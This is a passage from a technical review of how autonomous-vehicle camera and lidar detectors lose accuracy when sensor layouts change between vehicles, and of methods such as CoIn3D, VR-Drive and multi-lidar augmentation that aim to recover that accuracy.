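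CamShift allows a rough check of the predicted losses. In Embacher and colleagues' simulation, each camera shifts by about 0.5 to 0.7 metres between the SUV and the small car. For these shifts, the formula predicts a loss of 19 to 26 percent for BEVDet and 32 to 44 percent for PETR. The measured losses, by Bader and colleagues' definition, were 33 percent for BEVDet and 68 percent for PETR. The formula ranks the two detectors correctly but underestimates both losses, PETR's by a wide margin. The two studies used different training data and image sizes, so close agreement was unlikely, but a carmaker applying the formula to its own detector would face the same problem.

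Another source of error is that the distance between two layouts with the same number of cameras is the same in both directions, while the measured losses can differ. BEVDet lost 33 percent going from the SUV to the small car and 39 percent going the other way.

A carmaker could therefore use the distance to choose which vehicles to test first, but a small distance would not justify a release by itself. The measure compares only two layouts at a time, so it does not directly apply to a detector trained on several. It does not account for lens distortion or for differences in colour or brightness between cameras. It also relies on the calibration file being correct, so it does not reflect changes missing from the file.

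### Does position matter most?

Bader and colleagues conclude from the size of the fitted weights that changes in camera position are the main cause of the losses, followed by rotation and then field of view. For BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR, the weights are 2.2 to 2.4 for position, 0.3 to 0.6 for rotation and 0.1 to 0.3 for field of view.

This comparison is weak because the weights depend on units. If T were in centimetres, BEVDet's position weight would be 0.024 instead of 2.427, and position would appear to matter least even though every prediction would be unchanged.

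The fitted values also suggest that field of view is measured in a small unit, probably degrees or something similar. In BEVDet's formula, each unit of F adds K · α · λ_f = 0.036 to the predicted loss, so F would have to be about 28 to predict a near-total collapse from field of view alone. That value is plausible in degrees but impossible in radians. The formula ranks the losses among R1 and its copies well, with a correlation of 0.87 for BEVDet and 0.98 for PETR, which would be hard to achieve if it missed the collapse. If the unit is degrees, the weight of 0.227 per degree is not small, since a change of 28 degrees would add as much to the formula's distance as moving every camera by 2.6 metres.

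The experiment that removed one term at a time is a better guide because it doesn't depend on units. Without the field-of-view term, the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.33 for BEVDet and from 0.73 to 0.33 for BEVFusion. Removing the position term barely affects the ranking for BEVFusion and slightly improves it for BEVDet. Only PETR fits the claim that position dominates, because its correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.22 without the position term and hardly changes without the field-of-view term.

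Other experiments support the same conclusion about forward projection. When Li and colleagues moved and turned BEVFusion's cameras but kept six 80-degree views, its score fell by 3.4 points in one direction of transfer and 5.9 in the other. Changing the camera height lowered its score by more than 10 points, and changing the field of view usually left it below 20 percent. They call changes in the intrinsic parameters the greatest challenge.

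In Klinghoffer and colleagues' tests, Lift, Splat, Shoot, which uses the same kind of projection as BEVDet and BEVFusion, performed fairly well with height changes of up to 30 inches (76 centimetres), but the PETR-like Cross View Transformers did not. The dominant factor therefore seems more likely to depend on the architecture than to be the same for all detectors. A carmaker with a forward-projection detector would probably do better to keep the same lenses and let the mounting positions vary, although BEVDet still performed worse in CamShift when the cameras moved.

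Removing rotation from the distance measure changes no detector's correlation by more than 0.005, but rotation can still reduce accuracy. Klinghoffer and colleagues found that tilting the camera down by 10 degrees cut Cross View Transformers' IoU by 17 percent. A harmful factor can be useless for ranking layouts if it varies little among them or varies together with another factor. The removal test shows which differences separate R2 to R8 from each other, so another set of vehicles could give a different result.

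Units may also explain the poor result for Fast-BEV. Its fitted values are all round numbers (0.9 for α, and exactly 1 for K and the three weights), and they look like starting values that the fitting procedure never improved. If F is in degrees, equal weights make one degree of field of view count as much as one metre of movement. The distance then reflects little except field of view, the one change that did not make Fast-BEV collapse. Removing that term raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.68, and using the joint fit instead raises it to 0.59. The low correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the fit failed than that Fast-BEV's losses are unrelated to geometry.

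### Weak detectors and an untested one

The detectors performed poorly even on the layouts they were trained on. BEVFusion had the best average mAP, 0.163. In CamShift, BEVDet scored 0.442 and PETR 0.468 on the SUV they were trained on, and Li and colleagues' camera-only BEVFusion scored between 0.639 and 0.693 in their simulation. The benchmarks have different scenes and object classes, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that Bader and colleagues' detectors performed far below what the same designs can achieve. The team describes them as compact baseline configurations, and BEVFusion's input images were only 704 by 256 pixels.

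Low scores make relative losses less reliable. A 19 percent loss from 0.155 is a fall of 0.03, while BEVDet's score when trained and tested on the same layout varied by about 0.05 across layouts. A weak detector may also find mainly large, nearby objects, while a stronger one could also lose distant and partly hidden objects that the weak one never found. The near-total collapse under a new field of view is too large to be explained by these effects, and Li and colleagues saw it with a much stronger detector. The finer ordering of layouts, and the fitted weights that depend on it, are less certain to hold for a production system.

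Bader and colleagues had doubts about BEVFormer but did not test it. Those doubts may be compatible with its robustness in CamShift, which moved the cameras but kept the lenses the same. CamShift therefore does not show how well BEVFormer would perform with different lenses, the change that reduced performance most here. Running BEVFormer on R1 and its five copies would help to settle the question.

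## Training camera models to work on unfamiliar layouts

BEVFormer, which CamShift tested only with unchanged lenses, seems to perform poorly on recordings from real cars when the lenses differ as well as the camera layout. In a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, Kuang and colleagues trained a small version of BEVFormer on nuScenes and tested it on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars have longer lenses and higher cameras, where its mAP was 0.054.

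The CoIn3D method is meant to prevent such failures without any recordings from the new vehicle. It gives the detector a description of its cameras in a form the network can use and varies the cameras during training.

### From one fleet's cameras to another's

The experiments use three public datasets. The cameras on the nuScenes cars sit about 1.5 metres above the road, and five of the six have a focal length of 1,250 pixels. Waymo's five cameras sit at 2.1 metres, have a focal length of 2,050 pixels and leave the rear uncovered. The ride-hailing company Lyft used six cameras at about 1.7 metres, with a focal length of 880 or 1,100 pixels depending on the car. The detectors shrink all images to one width, which removes part of the difference, but a car at a given distance is still about 37 percent larger in the Waymo images than in the nuScenes ones.

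The table gives mAP for cars within 50 metres. BEVDepth is a forward-projection detector that uses lidar during training to learn depth. "Direct" means running the detector on the new dataset without adaptation.

| Detector | Source | Target | Trained on target | Direct | With CoIn3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | nuScenes | Waymo | 0.552 | 0.040 | 0.381 |
| BEVDepth | nuScenes | Lyft | 0.602 | 0.112 | 0.375 |
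| BEVDepth | Waymo | nuScenes | 0.475 | 0.032 | 0.349 |
| BEVDepth | Lyft | nuScenes | 0.475 | 0.102 | 0.303 |
| BEVFormer | nuScenes | Waymo | – | 0.054 | 0.249 |
| BEVFormer | nuScenes | Lyft | – | 0.149 | 0.237 |
| PETR | nuScenes | Waymo | – | 0.048 | 0.200 |
| PETR | nuScenes | Lyft | – | 0.013 | 0.332 |

Without adaptation, BEVDepth lost between 79 and 93 percent of the mAP it could have scored. When it was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, its translation error was 1.30 metres, about what random guesses within the two-metre matching limit would produce. CoIn3D recovered between 54 and 72 percent of the lost mAP and cut that translation error to 0.69 metres, compared with 0.53 metres for a detector trained on Waymo.

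BEVFormer transferred to Lyft better than the other two detectors, which is consistent with its good results in CamShift. BEVFormer had almost no advantage on Waymo, where the lenses differ more.

For BEVDepth, an earlier method, UDGA-BEV, had already recovered much of the lost accuracy, scoring 0.349 when trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo. CoIn3D's larger contribution is that it also works for BEVFormer and PETR. Most earlier methods did not support these detectors because those methods adjust a depth estimate, which BEVFormer and PETR don't make. CoIn3D lowers accuracy on the original vehicle only slightly, if at all. BEVDepth's score on its own dataset rose from 0.475 to 0.529 on nuScenes and fell from 0.552 to 0.538 on Waymo. Kuang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to using only every fourth frame.

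### Describing the cameras to the network

CoIn3D computes four maps from the calibration file, with a value for every position in the image.

The simplest correction is to multiply the features by 1/f², the inverse square of the focal length. A car's area in pixels grows with f², and so does the total strength of the features it produces, so the multiplication cancels this growth.

A ground depth map gives the distance at which each pixel's line of sight would meet a flat road. For a level camera, this distance is focal length × camera height ÷ rows below the horizon, as in the earlier formula.

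The ground gradient map describes how quickly this distance changes between neighbouring rows. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving up one row at a distance of 30 metres adds about 0.6 metres if the camera is 1.5 metres high, but about 0.43 metres if it is 2.1 metres high. The raw differences (Δz) vary too steeply for a network to learn from easily, so the map stores log(1/Δz + 1).

The fourth map describes each line of sight in Plücker coordinates, a nineteenth-century way of writing a line in space as six numbers. Three give its direction d, and three give its moment m, which fixes where the line lies:

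d = R K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ

m = t × d

Here R and t convert from the camera's coordinates to the vehicle's, the reverse of the earlier projection formula, so t is the camera's position on the vehicle. Suppose a camera on the car's centre line, 1.5 metres up, looks straight ahead. Its central pixel has d = (1, 0, 0) and m = (0, 1.5, 0). Raising the camera to 2.1 metres changes m to (0, 2.1, 0) but doesn't change d. Because all the cameras share one coordinate system, the map also shows the network how neighbouring images fit together.

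A small network layer turns the two ground maps and the Plücker map into features and adds these features to the image features. CoIn3D also passes along all four raw maps.

### Inventing other cameras during training

The other half of the method renders training images from virtual cameras. The software builds surfaces from the lidar points, separately for the background and each labelled object, and uses them to give every pixel a depth. It then places the coloured pixels in space as small blobs that a graphics card can draw quickly, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The size and opacity of the blobs are preset, so scenes don't need their own training runs, as they do with the neural rendering used to convert CamShift. The system draws about 450 images per second, so it can simulate a new set of cameras at every training step.

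Half of the training examples are renderings of this kind. The rest are original images, which the software randomly resizes to imitate other focal lengths. The focal length varies between 0.7 and 1.4 times its true value, the camera height between 1.5 and 2.2 metres, yaw by up to 20 degrees either way, and pitch and roll by up to 2 degrees.

These ranges include Waymo's camera height and, once the images are shrunk, its focal length. CoIn3D trained on no real Waymo images, but it did train on artificial cameras much like Waymo's, so the layout was only partly unfamiliar. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a lorry with cameras three metres up.

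Kuang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each one contributes, always going from nuScenes to Waymo with BEVDepth.

| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| Original BEVDepth | 0.040 |
| Varied images, no maps | 0.041 |
| Maps, no varied images | 0.215 |
| Maps and resized images | 0.314 |
| Maps, resized and rendered images | 0.381 |

Training on varied images alone did not improve the score. A car can look large in an image because it is near or because the lens is long, so a network trained on images from many lenses, without the parameters of each lens, gets contradictory training signals. BEVDepth has its own simple module that takes in camera parameters, and with that module, training on the varied images raised the score to 0.190.

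The inverse focal map helped most, raising mAP from 0.041 to 0.332 with varied images throughout. Adding ground depth then raised it to 0.365, the gradient to 0.375 and the Plücker map to 0.381. Because the maps overlap, this order overstates the contribution of the early additions. In a shorter training run, adding either ground depth or the Plücker map to the focal map gave about the same gain, raising mAP from 0.260 to 0.274 and 0.272 respectively.

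The ground maps assume a flat road, so the team also tested CoIn3D on six Waymo recordings with 16 to 22 metres of climb or descent. It scored 0.516 on these, above its overall average. This is reassuring about hills but provides little evidence about crests and dips, because a road with a steady slope is still flat relative to the car.

Kumar and colleagues use ground depth more sparingly in CHARM3R, a single-camera detector that averages two distance estimates, one learned and one computed from the point where an object meets the road. When the camera is raised, the learned estimate becomes too short and, they argue, the computed one becomes too long, so the errors partly cancel. They report that this improves performance at unfamiliar camera heights by more than 45 percent. Their proof that the computed estimate becomes too long is doubtful, because it drops a term that is not small. If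 that term is kept, the estimate stays exactly right on a flat road. They did see it become too long in simulation, though, possibly because the detector misjudges the contact point.

### Cameras, countries and labels

The fall from 0.552 to 0.040 can't be attributed to cameras alone, because the datasets also differ in where they were recorded and how they are labelled. Waymo's recordings come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View, while nuScenes was recorded in Boston and in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Lyft's were made around Palo Alto, in clear weather and by day. Waymo has only one class for vehicles, so Kuang and colleagues count nuScenes' trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles as cars, except when the detector was trained on Lyft.

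Differences in coordinates between datasets can also lower a model's test score. Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared six datasets in *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (2023) and found that some place the zero point on the road and others at the lidar on the roof. After they corrected for focal length, BEVDet estimated depth properly on new datasets but still scored badly because it put the cars at the wrong height. Kuang and colleagues avoid this by measuring from the road in all three datasets.

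One comparison helps separate the effect of the cameras from other differences between datasets. Zheng and colleagues used two German datasets from the same city, KITTI and KITTI-360. DETR3D trained on KITTI-360 scored 26.1 percent on that dataset but 3.2 percent on KITTI. After they resized all images to a common focal length, the transferred detector scored 34.6 percent on KITTI. A detector trained on KITTI itself, which has far fewer images, scored 31.0 percent. Resizing removed the loss, so differences in traffic between countries can't explain it.

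They also tested a Waymo-trained detector on digitally zoomed Waymo images. Reducing the focal length alone by 14 percent, from 2,070 to 1,780 pixels, cut the detector's mAP from 57.7 to 12.5 percent.

Kuang and colleagues created the third comparison themselves by rendering the nuScenes scenes twice, once with nuScenes' cameras and once with Waymo's, so that the streets, traffic and labels were identical. On the Waymo-style images, a detector trained on those images scored 0.436, one trained on the nuScenes-style images scored 0.126, and CoIn3D scored 0.401. Changing only the cameras therefore lowered the score by 71 percent, and CoIn3D recovered almost nine-tenths of that loss.

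This control somewhat favors CoIn3D, which trains on renderings from the same software and may have adapted to their flaws. But it suggests that camera differences cause most of the loss between nuScenes and Waymo, and that much of the gap that remains with CoIn3D on real Waymo images has other causes. Comparing methods on the same pair of datasets is still useful, since the change in streets and labels is the same for every method.

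### What changed after 2023

Zheng and colleagues corrected the input instead of retraining on new views. They resized images to one focal length, adjusted how much of the image the detector samples according to the camera's position, and aligned the coordinate origins. For DETR3D trained on nuScenes and tested on the other five datasets, the average score rose from 0.7 to 30.2 percent, and resizing alone accounted for 23.0. The metric allows some error along the line of sight. BEVDet gained much less, reaching 4.6 percent.

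Zheng and colleagues also showed that adding training data can lower accuracy. A DETR3D model trained on Argoverse 2 scored 17.4 percent on Waymo, but one trained on both Argoverse 2 and nuScenes scored only 5.2 percent. With the corrections, the model trained on both datasets scored 40.7 percent. In a later comparison by Kuang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues' method reached an mAP of 0.116 when trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, while CoIn3D reached 0.384.

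The other strand began with the converted recordings of Klinghoffer and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Using Synthetic Data to Address Novel Viewpoints for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes the commercial aim of collecting data once and reusing it for several types of vehicle. The team trained a separate model for each target position. In a side experiment, one model trained on a mixture of original images and three new viewpoints averaged an IoU of 19.0 percent over all the test positions, slightly higher than the specialised models' 17.7 percent. CoIn3D goes beyond such mixtures by also giving the network information about which camera took each image.

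### From detected cars to planned paths

An end-to-end driving model plans the car's path directly from camera images, so an unfamiliar view can affect the steering without first affecting a list of detected objects. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *VR-Drive* by re-rendering 146 nuScenes recordings with the cameras tilted, raised, lowered or moved along the length of the car. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

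Some models performed much worse when the camera layout changed. With the cameras a metre higher, DiffusionDrive's path error rose from 0.57 to 1.46 metres and its collision rate from 0.08 to 0.81 percent.

In April 2026, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tried to make a driving model more robust to changes in camera viewpoint without rendering new training views. They started with a model called World4Drive and added DA3, a 3D foundation model, which is a large network that has already learned from many kinds of scene to recover depth and shape from images. Their system computes a 3D position for each pixel from DA3's depth estimate and the calibration values, and it mixes DA3's internal features into those of the driving model.

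The table gives path error in metres, then the collision rate.

| Cameras | World4Drive | Hashimoto and colleagues | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved | 0.48 / 0.26% | 0.49 / 0.32% | 0.60 / 0.06% |
| Pitch +5° | 0.83 / 0.48% | 0.54 / 0.30% | 0.60 / 0.06% |
| Pitch −10° | 0.64 / 0.36% | 0.69 / 0.21% | 0.70 / 0.11% |
| 1.0 m higher | 1.06 / 1.29% | 0.63 / 0.42% | 0.69 / 0.11% |
| 0.7 m lower | 5.01 / 5.44% | 0.90 / 0.46% | 0.69 / 0.14% |
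| 1.0 m lengthwise | 7.10 / 6.40% | 6.61 / 5.21% | 0.72 / 0.13% |

DA3 helped most when the cameras were lower, cutting the collision rate from 5.44 to 0.46 percent. It also helped when the cameras were raised or pitched upward. When they were pitched 10 degrees downward, collisions fell but the path error rose slightly. The method failed when the cameras were shifted lengthwise, with planned paths still more than six metres off.

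The benefit came from DA3's internal features. Swapping in only its depth estimates made the model worse, with a path error of 4.58 metres when the cameras were a metre higher.

VR-Drive had the lowest collision rate in every row. It renders new views during training, and their range covers all five test positions, so the comparison favours it. When Cho and colleagues narrowed the range to exclude those positions, the average path error on moved cameras rose from 0.68 to 0.82 metres. A version without any of their additions had an error of 0.91 metres. The collision rate rose only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent, compared with 0.30 percent for the version without additions, so VR-Drive seems to work somewhat beyond the range of views it was trained on.

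Path error is a poor guide to safety here. The lowest path error in Cho and colleagues' test, 0.29 metres, belongs to AD-MLP, a model that doesn't use the cameras and extrapolates from the car's own motion. In CARLA, where a model's steering affects what happens next, AD-MLP had a driving score of 13.6, while VR-Drive scored 84.0 with the original cameras and 88.3 on average with moved ones. Moving the cameras is unlikely to have improved VR-Drive's driving, because the test used only a fifth of the usual short routes and differences of a few points are probably noise.

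Hashimoto and colleagues then looked for the cause of the lengthwise failure. They kept the images from the moved cameras but computed the pixel positions using the camera positions from training. The path error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres and the collision rate from 5.21 to 0.29 percent. So the model could handle the new images, and the correct new calibration values caused the failure. Cross View Transformers had failed in the same way in Klinghoffer and colleagues' tests, also after training on calibration values that barely varied.

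Leaving the old calibration values in the file does not solve the problem. If the cameras have moved a metre forward, software that computes positions from the old values will place everything ahead a metre too near and everything behind a metre too far away. This error may barely affect the score on a test that compares planned paths with a human driver's. Varying the calibration values and the images together in training addresses the cause.

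### When the values themselves are wrong

All these methods assume the calibration file is correct, and CoIn3D depends on it more than an ordinary detector does. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point on the road 30 metres ahead lies 2.9 degrees below the horizon. If the camera has tilted by one degree and the file doesn't record it, the ground depth map will place that point about 46 or 22 metres away, depending on the direction of the tilt. Kuang and colleagues' experiments all use the recorded calibration, so they don't show how much such an error would degrade detection. Cho and colleagues name sensitivity to calibration errors as a limitation of VR-Drive.

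Zheng and colleagues shifted camera positions at random by up to two metres. They presumably moved the labels to match, which would make this a test of a known change rather than of wrong values in the file. DETR3D lost only 1.6 points when the shift was sideways, whereas a real two-metre mistake in the file would have put most cars in the wrong place.

The tests that kept the old values come closest to an unknown change, although both teams meant them as diagnosis or as a baseline. For the single-camera model that Klinghoffer and colleagues tested, the harm depended on how the camera moved. With the old values still in place, raising the camera by 0.8 metres did no harm, but tilting it by 5 degrees reduced the IoU from 17.0 percent to 14.1 percent in one direction and 7.6 percent in the other.

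Separate research deals with incorrect extrinsic parameters. *NCGR* (2026), which addresses cameras that drift individually, describes two ways to handle these errors within the detector. Some detectors keep the usual projection but are made more tolerant of errors, for example by training with perturbed parameters, as Philion and Fidler did. Others rely less on precise calibration or do without it.

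*MapLightning* (2026) presents a model that draws lane lines and road edges from camera images without using extrinsic parameters. In the paper's tests, random errors in those parameters reduced the score of a rival model, which projects image features onto a grid, from 26.7 percent mAP on nuScenes to 12.8 with the largest rotation errors and 7.5 with the largest position errors. MapLightning stayed at 35.3 because it doesn't use those parameters and the images were unchanged. When a camera bracket slips on a real car, the images change too, and a model that has learned where the road appears from one fixed position can't be fixed by correcting a calibration value.

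## Changing the number, position or type of lidar sensors

Lidar measures distance directly, so lidar detectors avoid misjudged depth, the main cause of the camera losses. They still lose accuracy on a vehicle whose lidar setup differs from the one used in training, because the pattern of laser points on an object depends on the lidar's type and position. This section covers only known changes to that setup. A misaligned lidar is a different problem, which calls for an alignment check.

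### What a model learns from its training lidar

Most lidars on self-driving cars sweep a stack of laser beams, also called channels, around the vehicle. Each beam has a fixed vertical angle, and the spacing between beams determines how many strike an object.

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, measured the vertical spacing between beams in four roadside lidars. It was 1.98 degrees in a 16-beam model and 0.10 degrees in the densest part of an 80-beam model. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away covers a vertical angle of arctan(1.7 ÷ 40) = 2.4 degrees, so usually only one beam hits them at the wider spacing, compared with about 24 at the narrower. If the lidar takes a reading every 0.2 degrees as it turns, each beam leaves three or four points on a body half a metre wide. The pedestrian is therefore recorded as about four points at the wider spacing and about 85 at the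 narrower.

In data from a denser lidar, a pedestrian at 40 metres appears as a cluster of dozens of points. A network trained only on such data may not recognise a pedestrian who appears as a row of four points. The network also learns how point density falls with distance. An object twice as far away covers half the angle in each direction, so it receives about a quarter of the points.

The advertised number of beams is a poor guide to point density. The 80-beam lidar puts 21 beams on a car at 40 metres, compared with 7 if its beams were evenly spaced, because most of them point slightly downwards. A 128-beam model returned almost the same number of points from a car as the 80-beam one because its 48 extra beams all point above the horizon.

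Mounting height matters most close to the vehicle. Below the steepest beam is a blind area with radius

r = h ÷ tan θ

where h is the lidar's height and θ the steepest beam's angle below the horizon. For the 128-beam lidar, θ is 24.85 degrees, so the blind area reaches 3.2 metres from a lidar 1.5 metres up and 5.4 metres from one 2.5 metres up. A higher lidar also looks down on nearby objects more steeply, which can take them out of the dense band of beams. Cui and colleagues counted 5,911 points on a car 8 metres away with the lidar at 1.5 metres, but 507 with the same lidar at 2.5 metres. For distant cars the extra metre made little difference.

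### From a robotaxi to a bus

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (September 2025), by Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita of the self-driving company TIER IV, compares data from two vehicles, recorded in the same region of Japan and labelled under the same rules. RoboTaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around it. RoboBus has 40-beam lidars and short-range 64-beam lidars at its front, rear and front corners, because a single roof lidar would leave large blind areas beside its tall, boxy body. The team had roughly 21,000 labelled frames from RoboTaxi and 13,000 from RoboBus.

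The team used CenterPoint, a common lidar detector. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained network on new data, while joint training means training a network on both datasets at once. All the scores below come from RoboBus recordings, and the last two columns give average precision for two of the five object classes.

| Training | mAP | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTaxi only, unchanged | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
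| RoboBus only | 62.0 | – | – |
| RoboTaxi, then fine-tuned on 10% of RoboBus data | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| RoboTaxi, then fine-tuned on all RoboBus data | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Joint | 64.5 | 86.6 | 63.9 |
| Joint, then all layers fine-tuned | 65.1 | 87.9 | 61.9 |
| Joint, then some layers fine-tuned | 65.6 | 89.5 | 62.6 |

The RoboTaxi model lost 8.9 points, or 14 percent, when moved to the RoboBus unchanged. Using a tenth of the RoboBus labels recovered nearly all of that loss.

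The difference in sensors may not explain the whole loss. Buses account for almost nine-tenths of the shortfall relative to joint training, and the other four classes average 57.2 instead of 58.9. The RoboTaxi model was also weak on buses in RoboTaxi's own recordings, where it scored 49.7. Adding RoboBus data to the training set raised that score to 66.4, even though the data came from different sensors. The most likely explanation is that RoboTaxi's recordings contain too few buses, or too little variety among them.

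For the last row, the team updated only the layers they expected the sensor layout to affect. CenterPoint has four parts. The encoder summarises the points in each small column of space, the backbone finds spatial patterns, the neck combines patterns of different sizes, and the head outputs the boxes. The team froze the head because the objects and the labelling rules had not changed. They froze the encoder because both vehicles use mechanical lidars and merge their scans, so they expected its input to be similar on both.

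Updating only the backbone and neck gave the best mAP on both vehicles, but the gain over updating everything was about half a point. Tanaka and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference could be chance. The backbone and neck also hold 95 percent of the network's five million weights, so this method still updates nearly the whole network. Updating the head alone lowered the jointly trained model's score on RoboBus from 64.5 to 63.2, which is stronger evidence that the head isn't the problem. The team did not try freezing layers with only a tenth of the labels, where it might help more because a small dataset is easier to overfit.

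The model with the best mAP scored 62.6 on pedestrians, lower than the unchanged RoboTaxi model, so a carmaker should check the scores for individual classes before it replaces one model with another.

To avoid using human labels, the team also had a larger, slower detector label the RoboBus recordings, then trained the RoboTaxi model on these pseudo-labels. Its mAP fell from 53.1 to 52.0 and its pedestrian score from 65.0 to 58.6.

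### From one lidar to four

In *From One to the Power of Many* (September 2024), Uecker and Zöllner tried to prepare a model for new vehicles without any recordings from those vehicles. Most public datasets with labelled points come from a single lidar, while many newer vehicles combine several. Their task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every point. They measured performance by mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU averaged across the classes.

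They trained on a simulated 64-beam lidar in the centre of the roof and changed the training data in two ways:

- **Frustum Drop** removes all points inside a randomly chosen pyramid-shaped field of view. This imitates blocked views and lidars that cannot see all the way round.
- **Mis-Calibration** copies the whole scan, turns the copy by up to 0.05 degrees, shifts it by up to a metre horizontally, and adds it to the original. This imitates the dense, overlapping scan lines of several lidars. Despite the name, its purpose is not to cope with a wrong calibration file.

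The table gives mIoU in percent. The corner lidars have 64 beams each.

| Training | Original lidar | 1 corner lidar | 2 corner lidars | 4 corner lidars | Original position, 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 67.8 | 56.6 | 38.4 | 57.4 |
| Frustum Drop | 75.8 | 75.9 | 60.3 | 40.3 | 56.2 |
| Mis-Calibration | 74.9 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Both | 74.9 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 70.1 |

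With four lidars, the standard model received far more points than in training, and its score halved. The drop must come from the unfamiliar input, because the extra lidars only add information. Copying the scan during training removed most of the loss but lowered the score on the original lidar by about one point. Copying helped much less when the new lidar was sparser. With 16 beams, the standard model scored 19.7 and the model trained with both changes scored 29.1.

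Uecker and Zöllner also left out reflectivity, the strength of the returning signal, which manufacturers measure differently. Using it raised the standard model's score on the real dataset SemanticKITTI from 61.3 to 64.1, but that model then failed on other makes of lidar.

### Measuring the change without labels

Even a well-prepared model needs testing on the new vehicle, but labelling lidar points for this is expensive. Uecker and Zöllner therefore proposed Normalized Feature Similarity (NFS), which compares what the network computes internally for the same place seen through two lidar setups.

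The software first matches each point from the new setup to the nearest point from the reference setup, recorded at the same moment and no more than a metre away. The network has computed a list of features for each, f for the reference point and f′ for the new one. The software subtracts the reference setup's mean μ from every feature and divides by its standard deviation σ, so that features with large values don't dominate. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists and averages over all N pairs:

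NFS = (1/N) · Σ cos((fᵢ − μ)/σ, (f′ᵢ − μ)/σ)

An NFS of 100 percent means that the new setup leaves the features unchanged. In simulation, NFS explained 92 percent of the variation in how much of its original score a model kept. On the fitted line, an NFS of 80 percent corresponds to keeping about 85 percent of the original score.

On a real research car with four 128-beam lidars, Mis-Calibration raised the similarity (NFS) between one lidar and all four combined from 63.8 to 80.3 percent. This is weaker evidence than the simulation. The reference was one of the car's own lidars, not the lidar that recorded the training data, so a model that made the same mistakes with one lidar as with four would still get a high NFS. The data also had no labels, so the test could not show whether accuracy had improved. The method needs two setups that view the same scene at the same time, so it is better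 suited to checking a test vehicle before release than to raising alarms in customers' cars.

### What newer work adds

Uecker and Zöllner suggested directly training networks to produce similar features across sensor setups. *LightLoc++* (2026) takes a similar approach to localization, which means working out a vehicle's position from a scan. It pretrains a network on scans of the same scene taken simultaneously by several lidars, and rewards features that are consistent across them. The consistency training helped most in the hardest test, a move from a dense lidar to a much sparser one.

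*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, October 2026) changes what the network has to predict but not the input scans. Software merges successive scans into one dense model of the street. From a single scan, the network must label points throughout that model and recognise which places are empty. This should help it learn the shapes of surfaces instead of the pattern of scan lines.

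The method raised mIoU from 45.0 to 52.5 percent when a model trained on nuScenes was tested on Waymo, and from 43.4 to 50.2 percent in the other direction. Transfers to and from KITTI became slightly worse. Even the improved scores are far below the 70 to 75 percent that models trained on the target dataset reach.

Rist and colleagues conclude that pooling datasets does not by itself solve the problem. Training on all three together lowered the standard model's score on Waymo from 74.7 to 68.9 percent. But pooling helped on lidars absent from training. Adding KITTI to Waymo raised the score on nuScenes from 43.4 to 52.7, a larger gain than the new method achieved. For TIER IV, joint training improved the results on both vehicles, perhaps because its datasets come from the same country and follow the same labelling rules.

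As with cameras, tests across public datasets change both the sensors and the scenes, so they can't isolate the effect of the sensors. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a dataset that simulates six types of lidar in the same scenes.

### Missing points and unfamiliar points

If a lidar has too few beams to strike a distant pedestrian more than once, training cannot supply the missing measurements. To separate the effect of this missing data from the effect of the model's unfamiliarity with the new lidar, researchers need to test two models on that lidar, one trained on it and one trained on the old lidar.

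Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, made this comparison at Bosch. Their car carried 64-beam and 32-beam lidars that recorded simultaneously over 7,800 kilometres in six European countries. They published only relative scores. If the detector trained and tested on the 32-beam lidars counts as 100, the others come out roughly as follows:

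| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 118 | 94 |
| 32 beams | 111 | 100 |

Moving the 64-beam detector to the sparser lidars lowered its score by 24 points. Training on the sparser lidars recovered 6 of those points, so about three-quarters of the loss came from information missing from the sparser scans. The 64-beam detector found half of the objects once they had an average of 98 lidar points each, while the detector trained on the sparser lidars needed 70.

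The share of the loss that training on the new sensor can recover differs when the change is larger. In *OLISTER*, a master's thesis, Yücedağ (2025) moved a CenterPoint model from 128 beams to 16 in simulation, and its mAP fell from 0.972 to 0.554. A model trained on 16 beams reached 0.840, so training could recover about two-thirds of the loss. When the model trained on 16 beams received 128, its mAP fell from 0.840 to 0.668. A modest increase in beams thus seems to help an unadapted model, as it did at Bosch, while a very large one seems to lower its accuracy.

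Cui and colleagues trained their two detectors separately for each lidar, so unfamiliarity with the sensor should not have affected the results. With 16 beams, the detectors found only 17 and 5 percent of cars between 20 and 40 metres away, compared with about 90 percent with 128 beams. Yet they found 87 and 97 percent of SUVs at that distance with 16 beams. An SUV isn't that much larger than a car, so the low figures for cars probably reflect a shortage of training examples as well as the smaller number of beams.

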